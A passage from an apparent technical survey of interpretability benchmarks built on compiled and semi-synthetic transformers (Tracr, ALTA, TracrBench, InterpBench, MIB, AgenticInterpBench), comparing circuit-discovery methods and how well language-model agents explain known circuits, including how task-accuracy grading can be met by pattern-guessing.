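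RASP lets a programmer combine two selections with "or", for example to select positions that hold the same token as the current one or come directly before it, but Tracr restricts such combinations. The obvious way to compute "or" in a single head is to add the two sets of scores. A position that meets both conditions then scores 2, and one that meets only one scores 1. After multiplication by 100, the scores are 200 and 100, and softmax gives practically all the weight to the positions that meet both conditions, so the head computes "and" instead. Lindner and colleagues prove that when the two selections use separate variables, no choice of scores for a single head gives a correct "or", except in some very restricted cases.

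The programmer can get around this by creating a combined variable with a value for every pair of original values, but combining two variables with ten values each takes 100 dimensions. Some tasks have a workaround that needs fewer dimensions. For example, to sort a list with duplicates, Lindner and colleagues break ties by adding a small multiple of each item's position to its value. With changes like this, they compiled programs for all the tasks in Weiss and colleagues' paper.

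Compiled networks are also larger than they need to be:

- Tracr reserves a variable's dimensions in every layer, even if only one layer uses them.
- Its method for assigning layers doesn't always find the smallest network.
- An MLP that combines two categorical variables stores an entry for every pair of values. With more variables, the table grows exponentially. To recognise particular strings of five symbols, with ten possible symbols at each place, a simple lookup table needs 10⁵ = 100,000 hidden units.

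*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) avoids these tables with a compiler that stores a list of rules and uses one hidden unit per rule. ALTA also allows loops, by running the same layer repeatedly, so it could supply longer algorithms as test cases. One such algorithm finds whether a string of any length has an odd number of 1s by passing a result along one position at a time. A component in such a network can do useful work at a different position on each pass, so an agent that studied only one pass would miss most of the algorithm. But ALTA doesn't support probabilistic outputs either.

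### Putting a known circuit inside a language model

Neither Tracr nor ALTA includes layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component reads it. Sah (2026, *A CPU Inside an LLM*) points out that current language models also encode positions differently from Tracr's models and omit the constant terms that Tracr's MLPs rely on. Sah's compiler works with these features. It adds new dimensions to the residual stream of an existing language model and writes an arithmetic circuit into them, without training. On six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication, the modified Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, two small open models, reached 99.17% and 100% accuracy. The circuits have at most 2.4 million non-zero weights, in models with billions of weights.

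Sah aimed to improve arithmetic, but such a model could also test whether an agent can find a known circuit among billions of unrelated weights. This would be easier than finding a learned circuit, because the model's original computation doesn't use the added dimensions.

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained GPT-2-large on three tasks while also training part of its residual stream to match that of a compiled transformer. The model reached 99.9% on bracket matching, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition. Adding noise to the matched part of the stream hurt performance much more than adding it in random directions, so the model was using the program's variables.

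Results on unusual inputs were mixed. When the sequences were three times as long, accuracy stayed at 98.5% for brackets but fell to 2.8% for counting. Accuracy on four-digit sums was 0.9%. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model no longer represents the same variables far from the training data. Its program is therefore ground truth for only some inputs, and an evaluator would have to check which ones before marking an agent wrong.

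### TracrBench

RASP is slow to write, even for experienced programmers, which has limited the supply of compiled transformers. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to get language models to write the programs. They chose 121 simple algorithms, such as replacing each item in a list with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd. An early-2024 version of GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 49 of them, and the researchers wrote the other 72 by hand.

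Thurnherr and Scheurer then tested several models on the remaining 101 programs, with a prompt that contained the other 20 as examples, a description of RASP and parts of Tracr's source code. Each model had up to five attempts per program. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 57 correct. It got 96% right when writing Python for the same algorithms, so the difficulty was mainly RASP rather than the tasks. The RASP programs it got right were mostly short, and it scored only 0.29 out of 1 when each program was weighted by its number of RASP operations. Thurnherr and Scheurer expected later models to do better, and these figures are too old to show how well a current model would do.

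A program had to pass five checks:

1. It runs without errors.
2. It gives the same outputs as a handwritten Python function on 1,000 random lists of up to ten items.
3. It passes Tracr's built-in validator, which catches some programs that Tracr would not convert correctly.
4. Tracr compiles it to weights without errors, such as a division by zero.
5. The compiled transformer gives the correct outputs on the same 1,000 lists.

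Comparing outputs is enough to check the programs. They can use any algorithm that gives the right results, because Tracr records which component carries out each step. If a program fails on some rare list, the task description is slightly wrong, but the program still describes the network correctly.

Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP operations, and the longest uses 43. The largest compiled transformer has 2.7 million parameters, although it handles lists of at most ten items. Training a decompiler, which recovers a program from a network's weights, requires far more examples, so researchers generate them by combining operations at random. Thurnherr and Scheurer note that the resulting programs are often hard to understand and don't correspond to realistic algorithms.

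### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

Several features of compiled transformers make them easier to interpret than trained ones:

- **Sparsity.** Most weights are exactly zero, so the non-zero ones show which variables a component reads and writes.
- **Orthogonal variables.** Each variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition.
- **Variables aligned with single dimensions.** An agent can see the value of *is_x* by looking at one number in the residual stream. In a trained network, a feature is usually spread over many dimensions.
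- **Near-hard attention.** A head divides its weight equally among the selected positions and gives almost none to the rest.
- **No irrelevant components.** Every component either carries out a step of the program or does nothing at all. Localisation is then just a matter of finding the components with non-zero weights.
- **No backups.** Tracr computes each variable in one place, so ablating a component shows its full effect. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers hide part of it.

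With white-box access, an agent could reconstruct much of the program from the weights without running an experiment. A high score would then show that the agent can read tidy matrices, a skill of little use on a trained network. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream so that variables no longer line up with single dimensions. This hides the values from casual inspection, but the variables remain orthogonal and the model still uses hard attention. Compressing the stream or retraining the network, as in InterpBench, changes more of these features.

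Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, so, as with the microprocessor, failure would be stronger evidence than success. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that any method that works on trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, but Lindner and colleagues allow that some methods may depend on features that only real models have. The logit lens could be one such method. If an agent applies it to the running-fraction network just after the first MLP, it gets 0 at every position, because the final step reads only *frac_prevs* and the head hasn't written to it yet. On a model that builds up its answer gradually, the logit lens could show useful intermediate predictions. An agent that relied on it might therefore do worse on this small network than on a much larger trained one.

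The compiled algorithm can also be unnatural, in that a trained transformer may solve the same task differently. Weiss and colleagues compared their RASP programs with the attention patterns of transformers they had trained. The patterns matched the program for counting equal tokens with a BOS token. For reversing, the head that moves the tokens matched, but the head that works out the input's length had learned a different method. Their RASP program for sorting needs two layers, one to count how many items should come before each item and one to move each item to its place. Trained transformers with only one layer still sorted with 99.0% accuracy on average. Their attention was spread fairly evenly, and Weiss and colleagues infer that they counted how often each token occurs and filled in the output from the counts, a shortcut that works for a small alphabet.

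## Making compiled networks resemble trained ones

A compiled transformer implements a known program, but its weights are far tidier than those of any trained network. Researchers have tried to make the weights more realistic while preserving the known mechanism, both by compressing compiled networks and by training new networks to follow the compiled ones. Both approaches use gradient descent, which can settle on a mechanism that differs from the program, so researchers have to check that the resulting network still implements it.

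### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues introduced superposition into compiled models by shrinking the residual stream from *D* dimensions to *d*. They added a single matrix, *W*, with *D* rows and *d* columns, and used it at every layer. Each component writes to the smaller stream through *W* and reads from it through the transpose of *W*. They froze all the original weights and trained only *W*.

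The training minimised

*L*(output) + Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ − *ĥ*ᵢ)²,

where *L*(output) measures the error in the final answer, and *h*ᵢ and *ĥ*ᵢ are the outputs of layer *i* in the original and compressed models. The second term is there to keep the computation the same. Without it, any *W* that gave the right answers would do.

The model that computes the running fraction of "x" worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. Because Lindner and colleagues knew what each of the 14 dimensions meant, they could see what had happened to each one. With *d* = 8, the results were as follows:

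- The input dimension for "x" and the variables *is_x* and *frac_prevs* mostly kept separate dimensions.
- The dimensions for the other tokens disappeared, since the task only needs to know whether a token is "x".
- The dimensions for position went into superposition. This does little harm because a token has only one position, so no two of these features are active together.
- *is_x* and the input dimension for "x" overlapped in part, because they carry almost the same information.

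After compression, the model that sorts a list of distinct numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each item's place in the sorted list. The compiled model uses one dimension per possible place, whereas the compressed model seems to store the place as a single number. An agent that correctly reported this would be marked wrong if it were graded against the compiler's annotations.

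Compression also leaves components at zero if they are entirely zero in the compiled model, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH*. They trained new transformers instead.

### Interchange intervention training

InterpBench is a collection of semi-synthetic transformers, each trained by gradient descent to follow a known circuit. The training relies on interchange interventions, also called activation patching. The network runs on a base input, but one component's output is replaced with its output from a run on a source input.

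In interchange intervention training (IIT), the researcher pairs each component of the compiled transformer with one or more components of the new network. Training then applies the same intervention to both networks and penalises the new one if its output differs. In the earlier patch on the running-fraction model, where (c, x, a) was the base and (x, x, a) was the source, the new network would also have to output 1, 1 and 2/3. Over thousands of pairs of inputs, this pushes each paired component to carry the information the program assigns to it.

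IIT never intervenes on the unpaired components, which leaves a loophole. Suppose the network should compute 3*x* + 2 by adding the outputs of three components, and only A belongs to the circuit:

- A outputs 3*x* + 2.
- B outputs 5*x*.
- C outputs −5*x*.

B and C cancel out, so every output is correct. Patching A also has exactly the predicted effect, so IIT corrects nothing. But if the base is 1 and the source is 2, patching B alone changes the output from 5 to 10, even though B has no effect according to the answer key.

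Gupta and colleagues closed this loophole with strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which also patches components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. Let *H* be the compiled network and *N* the new one. Write *N*(*b*; *V* ← *s*) for the output of *N* on base *b* when component *V* takes its value from source *s*, and let *y* be the correct output for *b*. The loss has three terms:

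| Term | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | Loss(*H*(*b*; *V* ← *s*), *N*(*b*; *V*′ ← *s*)) | Paired components *V* and *V*′ that respond differently to a patch |
| Strictness | Loss(*y*, *N*(*b*; *U* ← *s*)) | A component *U* outside the circuit that affects the output |
| Behaviour | Loss(*y*, *N*(*b*)) | Wrong answers when nothing is patched |

Here "Loss" is cross-entropy if the outputs are categories and squared error if they are numbers. The IIT and behaviour terms each have a weight of 1, and for the 16 main models the strictness term has a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

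For later models, Gupta and colleagues changed the strictness term to patch a random selection of outside components together, choosing each with 50% probability. Patching them one at a time can miss backup components like those in GPT-2 small.

### The models in InterpBench

The collection has 86 models: 84 follow RASP programs and two perform indirect object identification (the Mary-and-John task). Gupta and colleagues count 85 RASP models and one for indirect object identification, but they list one program twice, and the Hugging Face repository has two versions of the indirect object identification model. TracrBench supplied 59 of the programs, and GPT-4 wrote the others. Khan and colleagues chose the RASP models for their test of agents because each model's program determines the role of each component.

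Gupta and colleagues gave the new transformers up to four attention heads per layer so that some heads could lie outside the circuit. Tracr usually needs only one or two. They trained the 16 main models until every intervention on held-out data gave the correct result, which usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

The Mary-and-John circuit is a simplified version of the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. One head finds the repeated name, another passes this information on, and a third raises the scores of all the other names. Each of these steps has its own layer in the new network.

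SIIT often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits? (2026)* describes an attempt to extend the benchmark with 30 more programs. Twenty-one of the trained models did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight usable models. A benchmark made this way will therefore favour programs that gradient descent can learn under these constraints.

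### How natural the models look

Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of compiled, semi-synthetic and ordinarily trained transformers that compute the running fraction of "x". They measured how much the weight distributions differed using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become less alike. The divergence from the trained weights was 6.87 for the compiled weights and 0.16 for the semi-synthetic ones.

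Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the networks lose accuracy in similar ways when components are disabled. They ran ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, at a range of thresholds, replaced the output of each rejected component with its average value, and measured the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the accuracy of the semi-synthetic models correlated at 0.80 with that of trained models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. Plain IIT did slightly better than SIIT on both measures, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. The strictness term may therefore make the models slightly less realistic, though Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a firm claim.

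This is fairly weak evidence of realism. A distribution of weights doesn't depend on their arrangement, so shuffling the weights in a matrix would ruin the network but leave the KL divergence unchanged. The second check is more informative, but it still compares small networks, each trained on one simple task.

Patching single components reveals a large difference between the semi-synthetic Mary-and-John model and GPT-2 small. In the semi-synthetic model, patching a typical circuit component changes the answer 99% of the time, and patching a component outside the circuit almost never does. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 small, leaving out the first MLP layer, which the original analysis had not classified. Patching a circuit component changed the answer only 2.8% of the time on average, against 0.9% for components outside the circuit, and some components outside the circuit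 had more effect than some inside it. An agent that patches one component at a time would therefore find the circuit in the semi-synthetic model almost immediately, but could easily miss much of the one in GPT-2.

### What the answer key leaves open

The strictness term only requires an outside component to have the same effect on every input, so the component can still add a constant that the rest of the network relies on. Zeroing it then breaks the model. In the network that subtracts the running fraction of closing brackets from that of opening brackets, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of the outputs. In most of the other main models, the effect was much smaller or absent. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

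Replacing one component outside the circuit at a time with its average had almost no effect, but replacing all of them together sometimes did. In the running-fraction model, no output stayed within 0.05 of its original value, and 84.1% stayed within 0.25, though 0.25 is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. The models that output categories kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. Large ablations can push any network's activations outside their normal range, so these failures don't prove that the circuit is wrong, but an agent's choice of tool does affect its grade. An agent that ablates with zeros may correctly report that a component matters and lose marks because the answer key omits it.

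SIIT also constrains only whole attention heads. A head can carry the right information through where it attends, what it copies from there, or both. The program doesn't determine which of these the trained head uses, so checking the key won't resolve a disagreement about it.

A more basic worry is whether the key is unique. If several programs compute the same function, a network trained from one of them might match the others equally well. Sun and Toneva used the InterpBench training technique to make their 600 networks from six programs that recognise permutations, so their results bear on this. Their measure, congruity, works like this:

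1. Take two networks and alter components outside each one's circuit, which gives a variant of each with the same mechanism.
2. For each network, check whether its activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
3. Repeat *n* times and let *s* be the number of times that a network was closer to its own variant, out of 2*n* comparisons.
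4. Compute 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

If the networks' own variants are always closer, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0. If they are closer only half the time, *s* is *n* and the score is 1, because the activations give no evidence that the mechanisms differ. The score of 0.01 between sorting and counting networks suggests that training preserved the difference between those algorithms, so naming one of them in the key is not arbitrary. The evidence is weaker for different ways of sorting, where the score averaged 0.43.

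The measure doesn't need a known program, so Sun and Toneva also applied it to trained language models on the Mary-and-John task. Average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier work by other researchers, who found different circuits in the two families.

Even when the algorithm is settled, it can have more than one correct description. In Sun and Toneva's theory, an interpretation is always relative to a chosen level of detail. "Sorts the list, then compares it with 1 to 10" is correct, and so is an account of what each head does in the process. A grader who has only one of these descriptions should not reject the other. Graders should also accept "finds each item's place, then moves it there" for the compressed sorting model, because it still appears to describe the model, although the compiler's account of how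 the model stores the place is wrong.

### How circuit-discovery methods score

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five methods of localisation:

- **ACDC** works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and removing those that have little effect.
- **Subnetwork probing (SP)** trains a mask that switches off as many components as it can while preserving the output. Edgewise SP does this for connections.
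- **Edge attribution patching (EAP)** uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection at once, which is much faster.
- **EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** averages gradients over several steps to get a better estimate.

Gupta and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC did best, though its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. They also calculated the probability that an AUROC drawn at random from ACDC's results would be higher than one drawn from another method's, which was 91% for EAP, 74% for SP, 56% for EAP-IG and 54% for edgewise SP. Earlier researchers had compared ACDC with SP on a handful of tasks, mostly using circuits that people had found by hand, and could not tell which was better.

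*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models (2026)* reports that missed connections made up 72% of EAP's errors and 75% of EAP-IG's on 16 InterpBench models. An agent that starts from a circuit found by either method would more often lack part of the mechanism than have irrelevant parts.

### Whether the ranking holds on trained language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, scores the same methods on InterpBench and on four trained language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks for the trained models include the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows the true circuits for these tasks, so MIB scores behaviour instead. It keeps the connections that a method ranks highest and replaces the rest with activations from a counterfactual prompt, one that calls for a different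 answer. It then measures how far the model's preference for the right answer departs from normal over a range of circuit sizes, where 0 is the best score.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for two versions of EAP and two of EAP-IG. One version of EAP estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its average, and the other estimates the effect of replacing it with a counterfactual value. One version of EAP-IG varies the inputs step by step, and the other varies the activations. The last column here averages the distances over all 11 combinations of model and task.

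| Method | InterpBench AUROC (higher is better) | Distance on trained models (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.72 |

All four methods easily beat random choice on both kinds of model, but they rank very differently on the two. The version of EAP-IG that varies the inputs comes last on InterpBench and first on trained models. EAP does better with average values on InterpBench, but better with counterfactual values on all 11 combinations. Arad and colleagues report newer methods, some of which beat these on trained models, but those methods have no InterpBench scores, so their rankings on the two kinds of model can't be compared.

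The reversal could come from the scoring rather than the models. AUROC measures how well a method finds the right connections, while the distance measures how well it preserves behaviour. MIB also uses counterfactual values to measure the distance, which probably favours methods that use them too.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison by scoring both kinds of model on behaviour. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edgewise SP on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks in trained language models. Each circuit had to be the same size as the known or published one. They measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts or, for one task about years, how often its answer was valid. EAP-IG had the best average on all ten InterpBench models but on only one of the four trained-model tasks. Edgewise SP was best on two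 of those four, but on the fourth, predicting the last letter of an acronym, it scored 33% while the other methods scored between 83% and 86%. So the ranking changes even when the scoring is nearly the same, although four tasks are too few to establish a new order.

The comparison also shows that behavioural scores can rank the worse of two circuits higher. Geng and colleagues tested a standard faithfulness score on pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method. The score compares the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's, after replacing activations outside the circuit with those from other prompts. The circuit that did worse on new prompts got the better score in 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on trained models. Replacing the outside activations with zeros instead raised these figures to 28.9% and 41.2%. The errors arise partly because the replacements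 change what the remaining components receive. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of 100 selected errors.

A false circuit can match the full model's answers more often than the true circuit does. On the InterpBench model that reverses a list, the known circuit matched 97.78% of the time, while the circuits that EAP-IG found matched every time. Because researchers know the true circuit in this model, they can see that a higher score does not make a circuit more correct. With a trained language model, they often have only behaviour to judge a circuit by.

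InterpBench therefore seems useful for rejecting methods that can't find a circuit at all, but a poor guide for choosing among good methods to use on a language model. Small differences in how well interpretability agents do on these networks are probably also a poor guide to how the agents would compare on a language model.

### Whether the training removes the difficulty

The main objection to InterpBench is that its training method may remove what makes trained networks hard to interpret. The strictness term penalises backups and side effects, both of which complicate the analysis of GPT-2. Each model performs a single task, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. Gupta and colleagues also left superposition out of their evaluation, because the models have too few features to show it.

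InterpBench acknowledges that its results may not carry over to larger models. It presents the benchmark as a "worst-case analysis", on the grounds that a method that can't find the circuit in these small models won't give faithful results on a leading language model. Lindner and colleagues make the same minimum-bar argument for compiled networks.

Contrary to the reply, the small models can be harder for the method in some ways. Gupta and colleagues found that the semi-synthetic models have very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the interventions worked perfectly, and suggest this as a reason for the poor results of EAP and SP. In Geng and colleagues' results, the circuits from EAP matched only 26% of the full model's answers on the InterpBench model that scales a list by its largest element, compared with 90% for the Mary-and-John task in a trained language model.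 EAP-IG scored 100% on the same InterpBench model, so a circuit that matches the full model does exist. EAP's failure to find it is therefore weak evidence of how EAP will do on a language model.

The reply is more convincing for an agent that relies on patching, since patching doesn't use gradients and SIIT trains the networks to respond to it predictably. If such an agent can't explain a semi-synthetic circuit, it is very unlikely to explain a network where the effects are smaller and the components also serve other functions. To make the test harder, Gupta and colleagues propose training each model to implement many circuits, and applying the constraints to subspaces of the residual stream rather than to whole heads.

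## How agents score on circuits with a known answer

AgenticInterpBench, which Khan and colleagues released in June 2026, tests whether agents can explain the circuits in InterpBench. It uses the 84 models that follow RASP programs and gives a reference role for each of their 163 circuit components. Khan and colleagues ran four language models on it, all inside an agent called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). The stronger models explained many components correctly and usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They were much less reliable at testing those hypotheses, and part of their score could have come from good guesses.

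### What the agent receives and returns

For each circuit, the agent gets white-box access to the network, a list of the components in the circuit, and up to five example inputs with their outputs. It does not see the program. The agent must return a tag and a one-sentence description for each component, plus a description of the whole circuit's task.

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
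|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Turns the value at each position into another value, such as a number or a replacement token | MLP layer | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier variables | MLP layer | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count or a fraction | Attention head | 32 |
| Indicator | Tests a token for some property and gives a yes-or-no signal | MLP layer | 15 |
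| Router | Copies a value from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

Khan and colleagues derived the answer key from the RASP programs and from InterpBench's records of which trained component matches which compiled one. In the running-fraction model, the first layer's MLP matches *is_x*, so its tag is "indicator", and one head in the second layer matches *frac_prevs*, so its tag is "aggregator".

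Always answering "mapper" scores 44%. A fairer baseline for judging the agents also uses each component's name, which shows whether it is an MLP layer or an attention head. Answering "mapper" for every MLP layer and "aggregator" for every head gets 104 of 163 tags right, or 64%, without running anything.

The circuits are also small, with an average of 1.94 components and a maximum of ten. Since the benchmark has only 43 heads, at least 41 of the 84 circuits have none. Those circuits can't move information between positions, so each output depends only on the token at that position and the position itself. If a circuit has only one component, describing that component is much the same as describing the task.

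### How HyVE works

HyVE takes the components one at a time and puts the language model through a fixed sequence of stages:

1. **Observe.** The model plans what to record, writes Python code to record it, and summarises the result. It may not intervene on the network yet.
2. **Hypothesise.** It states what the component computes, which positions or tokens the component uses, and what it contributes to later components.
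3. **Validate.** It designs an intervention, writes down the result that the hypothesis predicts, and runs the experiment. It then has to choose between "support" and "refute", and ambiguous results count as refutations.
4. **Try again.** After a refutation, the model returns to the second stage with a note on what went wrong. If the third hypothesis fails as well, HyVE leaves the component unresolved.
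5. **Report.** Once the model has worked through every component, it assigns the tags, writes the descriptions and infers the task.

Each stage also has a limit on the number of attempts to run code. HyVE supplies helper functions for common interventions such as patching, but the model has to find them in a directory and read how they work. Each piece of code runs in a fresh process, so it can't use variables from an earlier run.

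Running the whole benchmark with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $147.55, or $1.76 per circuit. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost $0.92 per circuit and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.40. Khan and colleagues ran the fourth model, the open-weights Qwen3-Coder-30B, themselves in about 10 GPU-hours.

### The running-fraction circuit

Khan and colleagues trace a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the first MLP layer of the running-fraction model.

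Claude first recorded the layer's output vectors for the tokens "x", "c", "a" and "b". The vector for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, while those for "c", "a" and "b" were 0.04 to 0.07 apart. Claude hypothesized that the layer marks each token as "x" or not "x", in the same way at every position.

To test this, Claude replaced the layer's output for an "x" with its output for a "c", then did the reverse. The effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 means the network behaved exactly as if the token itself had changed. Claude accepted the hypothesis, chose the tag "indicator", and wrote a description that closely matched the reference.

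The recorded vectors and the patches are both needed. The patches show that later components use the mark, but they would have worked just as well if the layer also distinguished "a" from "b". The recorded vectors make that unlikely, because the layer's output is nearly the same for every token except "x".

The head in the second layer was harder to describe. One agent correctly said that it computes the running fraction from the marks, but added that it attends more to the positions of "x". According to the answer key, it attends equally to every position so far, so the description received half credit.

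A simple calculation would have exposed the mistake. On the input (c, x), equal attention averages the marks 0 and 1 to give 1/2, which is the right answer. If "x" got twice as much attention as "c", the average would be 2/3. A head that attends more to "x" would therefore overstate the fraction unless something else corrected it.

The agent's experiment couldn't have revealed this. The agent planned to replace the head's output with its average and see whether the damage varied with the running fraction. That tests whether the head contributes to the answer, which the agent already knew from the list of components. Looking at the attention weights for a few inputs would have been simpler and more informative.

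For the running fraction, the arithmetic supports the answer key's claim about equal attention. SIIT doesn't guarantee that such claims hold for other heads, so an agent could lose marks for accurately describing a head that attends differently from the program.

### Scores for the four models

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also among the models tested, judged the descriptions. Each judge gave a component description 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong, but rated the task description only as correct or wrong. The lower of the two judges' ratings counts.

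To check the judges, two graduate students rated 110 component descriptions and 62 task descriptions by GPT-5.4 and Claude, without knowing which model had written which. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the two students was 0.80 for components and 0.96 for tasks. Between the students' lower rating and the judges' lower rating, it was 0.75 for components and 0.86 for tasks. A smaller check covering all four models gave 0.76 and 0.80.

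The judges are nearly as good as a second human rater for component descriptions, and somewhat worse for tasks. Khan and colleagues took the lower of the two judges' ratings, which protects against one lenient judge but not against a mistake that both make. This table gives each judge's average over the full benchmark before that step.

| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
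|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, judged by GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Descriptions, judged by Gemini | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Task accuracy, judged by GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Task accuracy, judged by Gemini | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.29 |

Each judge gave its own model's task descriptions higher scores than the other judge did, but both ranked the models in the same order. The final scores can't be higher than the lower of the two judges' averages, so no model scored above 0.60 for its descriptions. A model that got every component partly right would score only a little below 0.60.

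Khan and colleagues also ran each model three times on 31 of the tasks, which contain 55 components. With the lower rating, average task accuracy was 0.86 for Gemini, 0.72 for Claude, 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.29 for Qwen. The standard deviations were at most 0.05, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the order.

Claude had the best tag accuracy on these tasks, at 0.78, but Gemini scored 0.76 and Qwen scored 0.75 despite misidentifying most of the tasks. Qwen's 67% on the full benchmark is just three points above the baseline that uses only the component's type. Tag accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent understands a circuit. The descriptions are more informative and clearly separate Qwen from the others.

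### Where the runs went wrong

Khan and colleagues examined the steps behind the final answers for 17 components from ten tasks. They rated whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations and whether the planned experiment would test that hypothesis, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The last row of the table gives the share of code executions that succeeded in the repeated runs on 31 tasks.

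| Step | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis follows from observations | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Experiment tests the hypothesis | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code runs successfully | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The observations fully supported 16 of the 17 hypotheses from each of the three proprietary models, but only seven of Qwen's. In the other cases, Qwen often started from a valid but generic observation and added unsupported details.

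The agents did worse on the next two steps, and their weaknesses differed by model. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code runs failed. Claude's code almost always ran, but its experiments were often indirect or incomplete. The experiment ratings are less certain than the others because agreement between the two human raters was only 0.37 on this sample, but language-model judges ranked the four models in the same order.

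One circuit multiplies each number in a list by the list's length, so (2, 4, 6) becomes (6, 12, 18). An MLP layer computes the length from information gathered by an earlier component. An agent noticed that the layer's most active neurons varied with position, then proposed that the layer applies a nonlinear transformation to each token. This hypothesis has little to do with the observation, and the agent's planned experiment, disabling the three most active neurons, wouldn't test it.

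A better experiment would patch the layer's output at the first position with its output from a two-item list. If the layer supplies the length, the first output should fall from 6 to 4. If it only transforms the token, patching from a list with the same first token but a different length should change nothing.

In their code, models mixed up array shapes, misused the helper functions, forgot to allow for the beginning-of-sequence token, or left out the variable that HyVE reads the results from. A model that can't run its experiment gets no evidence to confirm a correct hypothesis, and it soon uses up its attempts. GPT-5.4 left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini, despite its better plans, and Claude left the fewest.

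Better helper functions could prevent many of the code errors, and stronger programming skills would help on any network. Weak experiments are harder to fix by improving the agent's tools. They are also likely to be a bigger problem on a trained network, where a component may have backups or several functions, so the results of a vague test will fit more wrong explanations.

### What Claude Code's score shows about grading

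Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Claude Code matched HyVE's task accuracy of 0.767, but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 of 31 cases and never loaded the model in four cases.

At that accuracy, about 24 of 31 answers are right. Only 15 cases included an intervention, so Claude Code must have got at least eight or nine tasks right without one. In the four cases where it didn't load the model, anything it reported about how the network works was a guess.

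The examples make such guesses easy. Someone who sees (c, x, a) become (0, 1/2, 1/3), along with a few similar cases, can work out the running fraction of "x". HyVE also relies on the examples, since its instructions tell the model to infer the task from them and the components, and to trust the examples if the two conflict. This is sensible advice for getting the task right, but it lets a model misunderstand every component and still get a full score for the task.

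Gemini's results fit this explanation. It had the highest task accuracy of the four models, even though more than a third of its code runs failed and its experiments were less sound than GPT-5.4's. Task accuracy seems to mostly measure how well a model spots patterns in inputs and outputs, which is the skill FIND tests and doesn't require white-box access.

Guessing could also help an agent describe the components. Suppose an agent has worked out that the task is to compute the running fraction of "x", and knows that the circuit is an MLP layer followed by an attention head. Because the MLP layer has no access to other positions, the agent could correctly guess that it marks each "x" and that the head averages the marks. A circuit with ten components would allow many more ways to divide up the work, but few circuits in the benchmark can be that large, since the average is under two components.

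An agent can run the network and make its own examples, so hiding the examples wouldn't solve the problem. Evaluators could instead use several circuits that perform the same task with different algorithms, such as Sun and Toneva's networks for recognising permutations. They could also ask the agent to predict the results of new interventions, which are easy to check using the RASP program.

A short list of examples can replace an experiment just as memory could for the published circuits that Haklay and colleagues used.

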